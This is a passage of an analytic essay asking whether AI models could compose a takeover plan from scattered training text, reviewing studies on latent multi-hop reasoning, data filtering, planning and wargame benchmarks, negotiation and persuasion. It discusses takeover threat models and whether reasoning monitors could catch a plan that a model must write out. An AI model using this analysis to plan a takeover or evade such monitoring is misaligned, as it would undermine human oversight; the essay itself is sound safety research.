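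| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right values |

The coins are a good test of whether a model can combine many documents, because each training example showed very few tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time.

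A model might also answer "add 14" because that is a common kind of rule. So for most questions, the researchers used a baseline: how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different hidden rule. There were 19 rules, so a model guessing among them at random would be right about 5 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all five tasks.

The model did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed on the cities, coins and hidden values. This suggests that it had probably identified Paris during training, rather than recalling memorised distances when asked about the city. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the prompts contained far fewer examples than the training data and the model couldn't reason in writing about them.

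GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave it (they left out the functions task because of the cost). On the cities task, this may be partly because GPT-4 learned to predict distances better in training, with an average error of about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but still better at working out the fact or rule behind the examples.

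The model did worst on the task closest to planning, which was feeding the output of one hidden rule into another. It beat the baseline by only 6 percent, even though the researchers had trained it on such combinations of other rules. When it only had to add or subtract, it beat the baseline by 20 percent. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

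### Pointing at a known concept

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation for this kind of inference in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated the experiments on cities and functions with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that the extra training had often done little more than add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. Training only such a vector, with the rest of the model unchanged, produced the same kind of inference.

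Their tentative explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses to answer many kinds of questions. Training on the distances finds a vector that pushes the model towards that representation whenever the code name appears. The model can then answer questions about food in the hidden city because it could already answer them about Tokyo. This might also explain another example in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act as if it were living in the 19th century on other topics too.

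If this is right, the results on cities are weak evidence for the recombination argument. Paris appears in an enormous number of documents, and the model only had to connect a new name to it. To produce a takeover plan, the model would have to construct something that isn't already familiar.

The explanation has gaps, though. The vectors that training found were very different from the one produced by the obvious method, which is to subtract the model's internal state for the code name from its state for the real city. They also differed greatly from each other when the researchers repeated the training. The inference was fragile too, since the model almost never identified the hidden cities or rules when the researchers adjusted all its layers at once, though it had some success when they adjusted one well-chosen layer.

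Models also find it harder to recognise which known thing explains an observation when they have only read about that thing. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied this kind of inference, called abduction. An example is deciding whether rain or a sprinkler better explains a wet lawn. They trained GPT-4o on several hundred questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the three, and asked for its name.

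GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but mostly failed on the other two. It became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing a page of words that began with vowels. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so it often noticed the pattern without connecting it to what it had read. Still, when the researchers trained models step by step to use more words that begin with vowels in a second experiment, the model that had read about Axolotl picked up the behaviour more strongly than one that hadn't.

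A planner often needs this kind of inference. When the army in the convoy example refuses the valley road, a good negotiator may remember a similar refusal from another war, and what it turned out to mean, without being told which war to think of.

### Joining two facts without writing

The simplest case of connecting scattered texts involves only two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented hundreds of married people and their birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay comes from a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the model in which city Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have seen the answer already.

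Researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o, on separate facts, using 30 phrasings of each question and answer. The models learned these facts almost perfectly. Their training also included 450 solved examples of questions that required combining these kinds of facts about other couples. The models did well on new couples when they could write out "Russ is married to Hay" before answering, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

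The result depended heavily on how the model had learned the facts:

| Where the two facts came from | Joined without written reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Some of the time |
| Both invented, in the prompt among unrelated facts | Some of the time |
| One invented, one known from the original training | About 20% of the time |

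In the last case, the researchers taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that an invented person's favourite programming language was, for example, Scala. The model could already name Scala's creator, and it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language straight away. It recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 65 percent of the questions, but it answered about a third of that number.

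Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is the linking fact. The model learns "Hay" as the answer to a question about Russ's spouse and, separately, as the subject of a question about birthplaces. The internal form that works for producing the name may not work for looking up the birthplace. The researchers tried storing the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, and rewarding the model for having "Hay" in its internal state at the right moment, but neither fixed the problem.

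In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of the people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's closest friend. With the best mix of such text, the model correctly answered 76 percent of the two-step test questions about these people. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, it got about 1 percent right, even though it could recall 82 percent of the single facts about them. The model had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts.

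Karmim's result looks like strong support for premise 1 of the scarcity argument, although the Llama model sometimes found the answer about the invented person who liked Scala, who hadn't appeared in any combined text either. The two results are compatible if success depends on how familiar the link between the facts is. People write about Scala in many contexts, whereas the friend who linked the two facts in Karmim's experiment was as obscure as everyone else in it. Most links in a takeover plan would be as familiar as Scala, because money, trucks and elections appear in all sorts of texts.

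Larger models do better, but accuracy improves slowly with size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), were only about 50 percent accurate on a very simple question that required going through another person to find a birth year. Most of the other designs it tested scored close to random guessing.

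Frontier models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that combine facts people rarely mention together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
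|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The scores for Opus and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more computation before it replies, and they raised Gemini's score on two steps from 46 to 60 percent. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be turned off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

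These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Three years later, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly all 128 times.

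### A planner that can write

A model planning a long operation can write out its reasoning as it goes. Each fact it writes down becomes part of the text it is working from, so the next step requires recalling only one more fact. The models in Balesni's study could combine separately learned facts when they were allowed to write, so their failures when reasoning silently don't show that a model couldn't compose a plan from scattered texts.

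Even the strongest models still benefit from writing out their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that intermediate reasoning substantially improved frontier models' answers in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-6 Astra worked through elementary steps internally and wrote out only the crucial ones. Without writing, a chain of four facts was too long for every model Greenblatt tested. A takeover plan would involve far more than four, so a planner would almost certainly need to write out some of its reasoning.

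If a model can't work out a complicated plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads its reasoning has a chance to catch the plan. Balesni and colleagues began their work partly with this kind of monitoring in mind, but they warn against relying on their results for it. The facts a model needs for a harmful task may already be in its prompt, where it can more easily combine them without writing out its reasoning.

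A model that writes out its reasoning still has to work out which facts are relevant. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" already indicates which facts to look up and in what order. A person who asks for a takeover plan doesn't say that the plan depends on how long a city's grain lasts. The model has to think of that itself, from among the millions of facts it knows, and GPT-4o's trouble with Axolotl suggests that this can fail even with only three chatbots to choose from. A model that writes at length can at least try many possibilities, for example by listing everything a large organisation consumes and checking each item in turn. This kind of search is slower than having the right idea at once, but the tests that allowed only an immediate answer don't measure it.

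### Removing medicine from the training text

The experiments so far added facts to a model. Researchers can test the scarcity argument more directly by removing a subject from the training text and seeing whether the model can do without it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models of several sizes, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. The data was a collection of educational web pages. A small classifier identified the medical words and phrases, and the researchers replaced them with a blank marker. They left in everything else, including biology and chemistry.

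The largest filtered model was so bad at predicting medical text that a model trained on the full collection could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Outside medicine, scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

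So a model trained on plenty of biology couldn't reconstruct medicine from it. The effect also grew with model size over the range that Rathi and Radford tested, though one would expect it to shrink if larger models were better at filling the gap by reasoning. This is the best evidence for premise 1, that performance follows examples.

However, the experiment removed more than is missing under the scarcity argument. Medicine consists largely of particular facts, such as which drug treats which disease, and nobody could deduce most of them from a biology textbook. Rathi and Radford removed those facts along with the texts that explain how doctors use them. For takeover, the texts on supply, bargaining and government are all still there, and only the text that joins them is missing. In a fairer test, researchers could remove every account of an airlift, such as the Berlin airlift of 1948 and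 1949, but keep texts about aircraft, coal, food and diplomacy, and then ask the model to plan an airlift. None of these filtering experiments removed the texts that combine subjects while keeping the texts on each subject.

Small fragments of text also mattered a great deal. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead of individual words, the loss of efficiency was only about 30-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from medical remarks in documents about something else, such as a news report on Syria that explains how sand flies spread a disease. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French in a similar way, from sentences quoted in English pages. Adding even a few random errors to the classifier's word labels also made the filtering much less effective.

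Counting the texts on a subject may underestimate what a model can learn about it, because remarks that would be useful to an AI planning a takeover may appear in books on almost anything.

### How much text brings the knowledge back

How quickly a filtered model can recover also matters, because premise 2 of the scarcity argument allows for a few usable examples. If a model with good general training needs very little text to learn a new subject, those few may be enough.

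O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about hazardous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the training documents. The models then did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, but performed normally on unrelated subjects. The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Methods that suppress knowledge after the original training failed after less than a tenth as much.

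Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering was much easier to undo. They removed medical documents from the training text of a model with about one billion parameters, then trained it on medical research papers. After only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried a stronger method, in which every fiftieth training step was followed by one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, still only 0.01 percent of its original training text.

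| | Rathi and Radford | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Medical words and phrases | Documents on hazardous biology | Medical documents |
| Largest model | 1.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 1 billion |
| Main measure of knowledge | Predicting medical text, exams, written answers | Questions on the subject | Predicting medical text |
| Text needed to undo filtering | Far more than to undo suppression after training | Resisted about 300 million tokens | 0.1 million tokens |

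I suspect the gap between 0.1 million and 300 million tokens is mostly because the researchers measured different things, rather than because some filters worked better than others.

A model can get better at predicting research papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning the facts an exam tests. The models also differed in size and subject.

Planning a takeover is even further from predicting text. The published work on coups alone runs to far more than 100,000 tokens, so a model has read enough to write convincingly about them. The three studies don't show whether it has read enough to plan one well, because none of them tested any kind of planning.

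The models in these studies are also much smaller than the ones people now use. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

### Documents supplied at the time of use

After training, a model can still read texts that were missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about the missing subject along with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. Rathi and Radford also mention search tools as a way a filtered model might regain what it lost.

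An AI agent with access to a library or the internet could therefore look up many of the facts missing from its training. This weakens the scarcity argument when somebody has written the missing information down, such as the capacity of a port. It weakens the argument less when nobody has. The summaries in O'Brien's test contained the answers, but no document contains a takeover plan that has worked.

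An agent can collect the parts, and even fairly weak models can join two of them once they are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with the facts for every step of a question. With the question and tables repeated several times, it followed chains of two and three steps perfectly and chains of four more than 75 percent of the time, without writing out any intermediate steps. But following those chains only required matching one entry to the next. A planner with a hundred documents open would also have to notice when a figure in one makes a promise in another impossible to keep.

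## How well models plan, bargain and manage resources in tests

At the start of every military operation, before anyone proposes a course of action, a planning team reads orders, intelligence reports and legal advice, some of which conflict, and works out what the problem is. American doctrine calls this step mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty language models do it.

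### Reading a crisis

Planning experts wrote ten invented crises set in real countries. For each one, a model received ten to twelve documents and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items. Most describe something a sound brief should contain, and about an eighth describe a specific mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A separate AI model graded each brief against the items.

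The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Because some items matter more than others, the researchers also calculated a weighted score. A brief earns 2, 5 or 9 points for each requirement it meets and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake it makes:

score = (points earned − points lost) / points available

A perfect brief would score 1. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.574, and the weakest of the sixteen main models scored about 0.30.

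The models did much worse when they had to go beyond what a document stated:

| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met, all models together |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58.1% |
| The model must assemble it from several | 49.0% |
| No document states it, so the model must infer it | 33.4% |

Every model showed the same gradient. In one crisis scenario, an American force has to protect civilians in Cuba, and one requirement was to explain how protecting them would weaken the regime. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weak points in one part of its brief and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but it never explained the connection, even though the brief contained all the facts needed to infer it.

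About 60 percent of the failed requirements were outright omissions like this one, and fewer than 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. The researchers sorted the failures by keywords in the grader's explanations, which left 28 percent unsorted. Separately, the average brief contained about four of the listed mistakes. The models were best at stating the limits on an operation (72 percent) and worst at saying what the commander would still need to find out (31 percent).

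More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high made them produce ten to a hundred times as much reasoning, but no score changed by more than 0.08, and some fell. The models apparently didn't use the extra reasoning to check every fact against the others.

The word limit explains some of the omissions. An average crisis has about 110 requirements, so a brief has roughly 27 words for each. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078.

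The 62 percent score is also hard to interpret, because no people took the test. Writing such a brief takes a planning team a week or more, and the researchers had their experts work on the items instead. Four qualified planners who graded the same sample of answers agreed with each other only moderately, so even an excellent human team might score well below 100 percent.

The use of an AI grader is a smaller concern. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), AI judges ruled twice on the same 378 actions in a scripted exercise. When a judge set the odds of success freely, 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes changed on the second run, compared with 3 to 6 percent when the judge started from a rulebook's odds. MA-Bench's grader works from a fixed list, which is closer to the rulebook method, and graders from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

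Three of the four MA-Bench researchers work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers and has worked for the US military. The company benefits when a test reveals a large gap in planning skill. It has published the documents, items and graded briefs, so outsiders can check the results.

MA-Bench measures a combination of skills, though only for the first step of planning. Nobody had published the crisis documents before, but the models had read the doctrine that describes what a good brief contains. They were applying a familiar method to an unfamiliar situation, roughly as the recombination argument assumes a takeover planner would. They could often assemble an answer from several documents, which supports premise 6, that models can combine familiar parts in new ways. The drop to 33.4 percent is a reason for caution about premise 7, that they can do so at the length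 a takeover plan needs, because a long plan would depend on many such inferences.

### Strategy against an opponent

The crises in MA-Bench do not change while the model writes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, so each faced an opponent that was also planning. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

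On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

This tests skills in combination, since a good signal depends on a good prediction and affects what the opponent does later. The models combined them to some extent. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Its mid-level actions went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time.

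The results reversed in scenarios with a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. When a deadline approached, it became willing to use nuclear weapons. However, the reversal is based on very few games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one, and those six games account for much of the change in both models' records. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so other parts of the scenario may have contributed.

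In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. It wrote that desperation might override whatever had kept GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, but it still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. As with the brief on Cuba, Claude failed to use an important point it had written down.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames to study nuclear crises, argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) that wargames are a method for studying human judgment under pressure, so games between models show how models behave, not how people would. This criticism of how people interpret such games matters less here because we want to learn about the models, although a plan that works on another model may still fail on a human government.

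They also argue that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or living with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. This might explain why no model chose any of Payne's eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

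If that's right, the result supports premise 1, that performance follows examples. But it would not be reassuring about takeover, because the models have plenty of examples of coercion. Payne suggests two other possible explanations, that training may make models reluctant to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave a losing player little reason to concede.

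Diplomacy is a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War. Its seven players negotiate, often privately, and then submit their orders at the same time. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played it at a human level after special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness that describes the board in words and lists the legal moves, so that ordinary language models can play without such training.

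Even fairly small models could finish a game, and larger ones generally scored higher. But the models gave invalid orders 6 to 14 percent of the time. In the main test they played against six copies of one small model, so the results don't show how they would do against good human players.

Negotiation also seemed to interfere with strategy. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored a rival model, Kimi-K2, when the players couldn't talk, but had no clear lead when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations with its allies made o3 less likely to take their territory.

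The models also tended to play too passively. In one small model, Mistral-Small, 58.9 percent of orders told units to stay where they were. The researchers suggest that models may have seen little text on Diplomacy strategy. They then wrote increasingly blunt instructions to attack, which reduced the share to 24.1 percent. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 9 of 10 games with the final instructions, up from 3 of 10.

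About a page of advice therefore made up for much of what training had left out. This weakens the scarcity argument, since a shortage of examples may be easy to fix. But the advice came from people who understood the game and could test each version by replaying it. Nobody could improve advice on takeover in the same way.

### Turning plans into moves and dividing a budget

A player with a good plan can lose to one who carries out a worse plan better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had four models play the board game Risk, in which players place troops, attack their neighbours and try to control most of the map. Each model had 90 seconds to plan each turn and another 90 seconds to carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games. Four equally strong players would have won about eight each.

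Ekne then had four models write plans and the same cheap Gemini model carry them all out. The planners won 10, 8, 8 and 6 games, a spread that could easily be due to chance. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.5 replaced the older GPT-5.1. Even so, much of Gemini's lead seems to have come from how it carried out its turns, since it was better than the others at following one conquest with another.

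Risk requires several skills, but they all concern one map and one kind of resource. Its rules and common strategy advice are also easy to find online, so the models' training data probably included both.

Civilization-style games are a harder test of combining skills. A player runs a society over hundreds of turns and has to choose between research, government, diplomacy, city building, settlement and the army. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an open-source game of this kind. All six areas depend on what the cities produce, so a new army unit may mean one less granary. If the player neglects granaries and markets early, the cities produce less of everything later.

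Earlier harnesses had the model plan every area in a single answer. When an enemy approached, the model tended to focus the whole plan on that threat, so it kept building soldiers and put off the investments that would have paid for a stronger army later.

Jin and colleagues' harness has the model write a separate plan for each area, so it can change the military plan in an emergency without cancelling the others. The harness also lets the model look up details as needed, describes the map in words, and has the model set goals every six turns and check its progress. The table shows averages over ten games with the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. The last row shows the earlier harness with the best overall score out of five.

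| Version | Overall score | Technologies | Buildings | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Without the map in words | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| Without looking up details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| Without regular goals and checks | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |
| Best earlier harness | 47.8 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 24.4 |

The new harness's clearest gain was in buildings, where it beat all five earlier harnesses by a statistically significant margin. It also had a higher overall score than the two strongest of them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

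The version without regular goals is the most informative about long plans. The model still reacted to threats, and its military strength was slightly higher than with the full harness. But it abandoned research halfway and switched projects before finishing buildings. It could make sensible choices each turn but failed to keep to a plan long enough to benefit from it.

This suggests that the weakness came partly from how the harness presented the problem, and a better harness may fix much of it. But people wrote the strategic advice in the prompts for each part of SAGA, and Jin and colleagues say models can't reliably set goals or learn from past games without such advice. The game also has public manuals and many fans who write about it, whereas the people best placed to write such advice about takeover would mostly be trying to prevent one.

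Practice on the same map improved models' scores more than the choice of harness did. After each game, a model wrote down what had gone wrong and used those notes in the next. Over five games, the score rose from 57 to 90 with the new harness, and from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80 with two of the earlier ones.

### Bargaining over one thing or several

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on negotiation exercises adapted from business school classes. Business schools have taught negotiation for decades, so the models had probably been trained on a lot of text about similar cases, if not these exact ones.

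The researchers score a deal by comparing it with what each side would get by walking away. Suppose a seller could get $100,000 for a house elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $150,000. Any deal between them creates a gain of $50,000, which the researchers call the pie. At a price of $130,000, the seller gets $30,000 of the pie, or 60 percent.

GPT-5 negotiated against MBA students at the end of their negotiation course. When they bargained only over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the value being divided, on average. When they bargained over several terms of a job offer, the students took 53.8 percent, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

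Bargaining over price alone is close to a single skill. When there are several terms, a negotiator also has to work out what the other side cares about, since conceding on the start date may win a higher salary. GPT-5 lost its advantage in the exercise that relied more on combining these skills. The exercise itself may not explain the loss, because the students had just received coaching on that kind of negotiation and the main analysis covered only 40 sessions.

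In another job negotiation, the researchers measured how much of the maximum possible joint value each pair of negotiators created. Human pairs averaged 87.4 percent. Pairs made up of two copies of the same model scored higher or lower than that, depending on the model and on whether a harness helped it track the other side's interests and plan each round.

| Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
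|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The harness helped weaker models most, but in negotiations over several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's numerical accuracy fell from 80.0 to 56.8 percent when it used the harness, perhaps because the extra notes and plans gave it more to track. The strongest models stayed accurate, so newer models may be able to handle strategy without the loss of numerical accuracy seen in an older one.

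Models are less good at taking time into account. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains where each side has private information. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain. With the cost of delay included, the share of the gain they captured fell to 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for an ideal negotiator. The models took about three rounds on average, and the ideal negotiator took 1.25.

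The models negotiated good terms but took too long to do it. A test that scored only the terms would have missed the delay. In a larger plan, a late agreement can be as harmful as a bad one, for example if flour for a besieged city arrives after a truce has ended.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models in nine bargaining settings, including one with a monopoly and one with deception. It found that the models lacked strategic depth, but bargained considerably better with feedback based on economic measures of a good deal, whether through prompts or further training.

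PieArena covers only negotiations between two sides, whereas Cortés had to hold together a coalition of cities with different grievances. The game Diplomacy comes closer to that, but its fixed rules determine what each ally can do.

### Persuading people

Of the skills in this group, persuasion is the one where models have most clearly overtaken people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

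The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

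The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it and studied its answers. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true.

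Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the change in people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

This tests one skill, on subjects that people often argue about in print. A longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them about ten times as much.

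A model that is very good at open persuasion may therefore be poor at covert persuasion. The two conditions also differed in how much people heard about the subject, since a conversation about basic income covers it far more thoroughly than passing remarks do. But this difference is part of the difficulty of persuading people secretly, because the long, fact-filled messages that made AI so effective in Hackenburg's experiments are easy to notice.

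### Supplies and simulated firms

In supply chains, a small change in sales can cause a large swing in production, even when every firm acts sensibly on what it can see. This is called the bullwhip effect. When customers buy slightly more than usual, a shop may order extra stock in case the increase continues. The wholesaler sees a bigger increase than the shop did and orders extra stock too, so the increase grows as orders pass up the chain to the factory.

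*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) placed language models at different stages of a supply chain. Like people, the models produced the bullwhip effect even when information about demand was clear, though their orders varied much less than people's do. Textbooks have described the effect and its remedies for decades, so the models had almost certainly read about it, but they still produced it when each managed only one stage.

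The result fits the worry that many copies of a model may coordinate badly. However, the researchers were testing whether models could stand in for people in such experiments, so the result doesn't show how well the models would do if told to avoid the problem.

Other tests separate knowledge of logistics from the ability to use it. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) includes both questions about supply chains and long jobs that a model must complete with software tools. Models do the jobs with and without a written procedure, which addresses the scarcity argument quite directly by measuring how much they depend on someone having already written down the steps. But the jobs are ordinary ones that many companies do every day.

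Running a simulated firm requires more skills at once. In *Market-Bench* (2026), models run competing firms. Each buys stock on a limited budget, sets its prices and writes advertisements that determine which customers see its products. It has to coordinate these decisions, because it can only sell products that are in stock and that customers have seen. This comes close to the definition of composition used here, and it also involves opponents. But purchasing, pricing and advertising are routine parts of the same business, and the models' training data includes a great deal about how they fit together.

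Another advantage of production simulations is that a computer can often calculate how well a firm could have done. *Factory-simulator* (2026), for example, compares manufacturing decisions with those of an optimisation program. This is possible because the researchers wrote the factory's rules, which nobody could do for a whole society.

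## Whether a plan that reads well would work

Most tests of planning grade only the written document. MA-Bench, for example, scored briefs that no commander ever used, so a model could do well on it with advice that would have failed in the field. A stronger test is to carry out the plans and compare the results with what readers expected. Researchers have done this with research ideas, which are small plans with a goal, a method and a list of experiments.

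### Ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 ideas for research on language models to researchers, one each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours building and testing their ideas, then wrote short papers. Neither they nor the reviewers knew where an idea came from. The table compares the reviewers' average scores, from 1 to 10, for the ideas alone and for the finished projects.

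| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than people's ideas on every measure before they were carried out, and lower on every measure afterward. Scores for effectiveness, meaning how well the proposed method works, fell by 1.88 points for the model's ideas and by 0.05 for people's. A difference this large between the two drops would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.003).

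The final ranking is much less certain. When each project gets one average score, the lead of people's ideas in effectiveness is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It becomes significant only if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, which overstates the evidence because four or five reviews cover the same project. So there is good evidence that the model's ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse.

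Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative or used a lot of computing power. The model was also worse at judging what researchers could afford. Six of its ideas called for studies with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the result, so most of the drop must have other causes.

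The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Later studies have used other methods rather than repeating the experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from six models with human papers. Reviewers rated the proposals 11 points lower overall, whether or not a person had had a matching idea. On execution, the gap was 8 points for proposals that matched a person's idea and 15 for those that didn't. If that holds for other kinds of plan, models are weakest on practical details when nobody has tried the idea before. The reviewers may have marked the proposals down for their style, since they flagged 86 percent of them as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the human papers.

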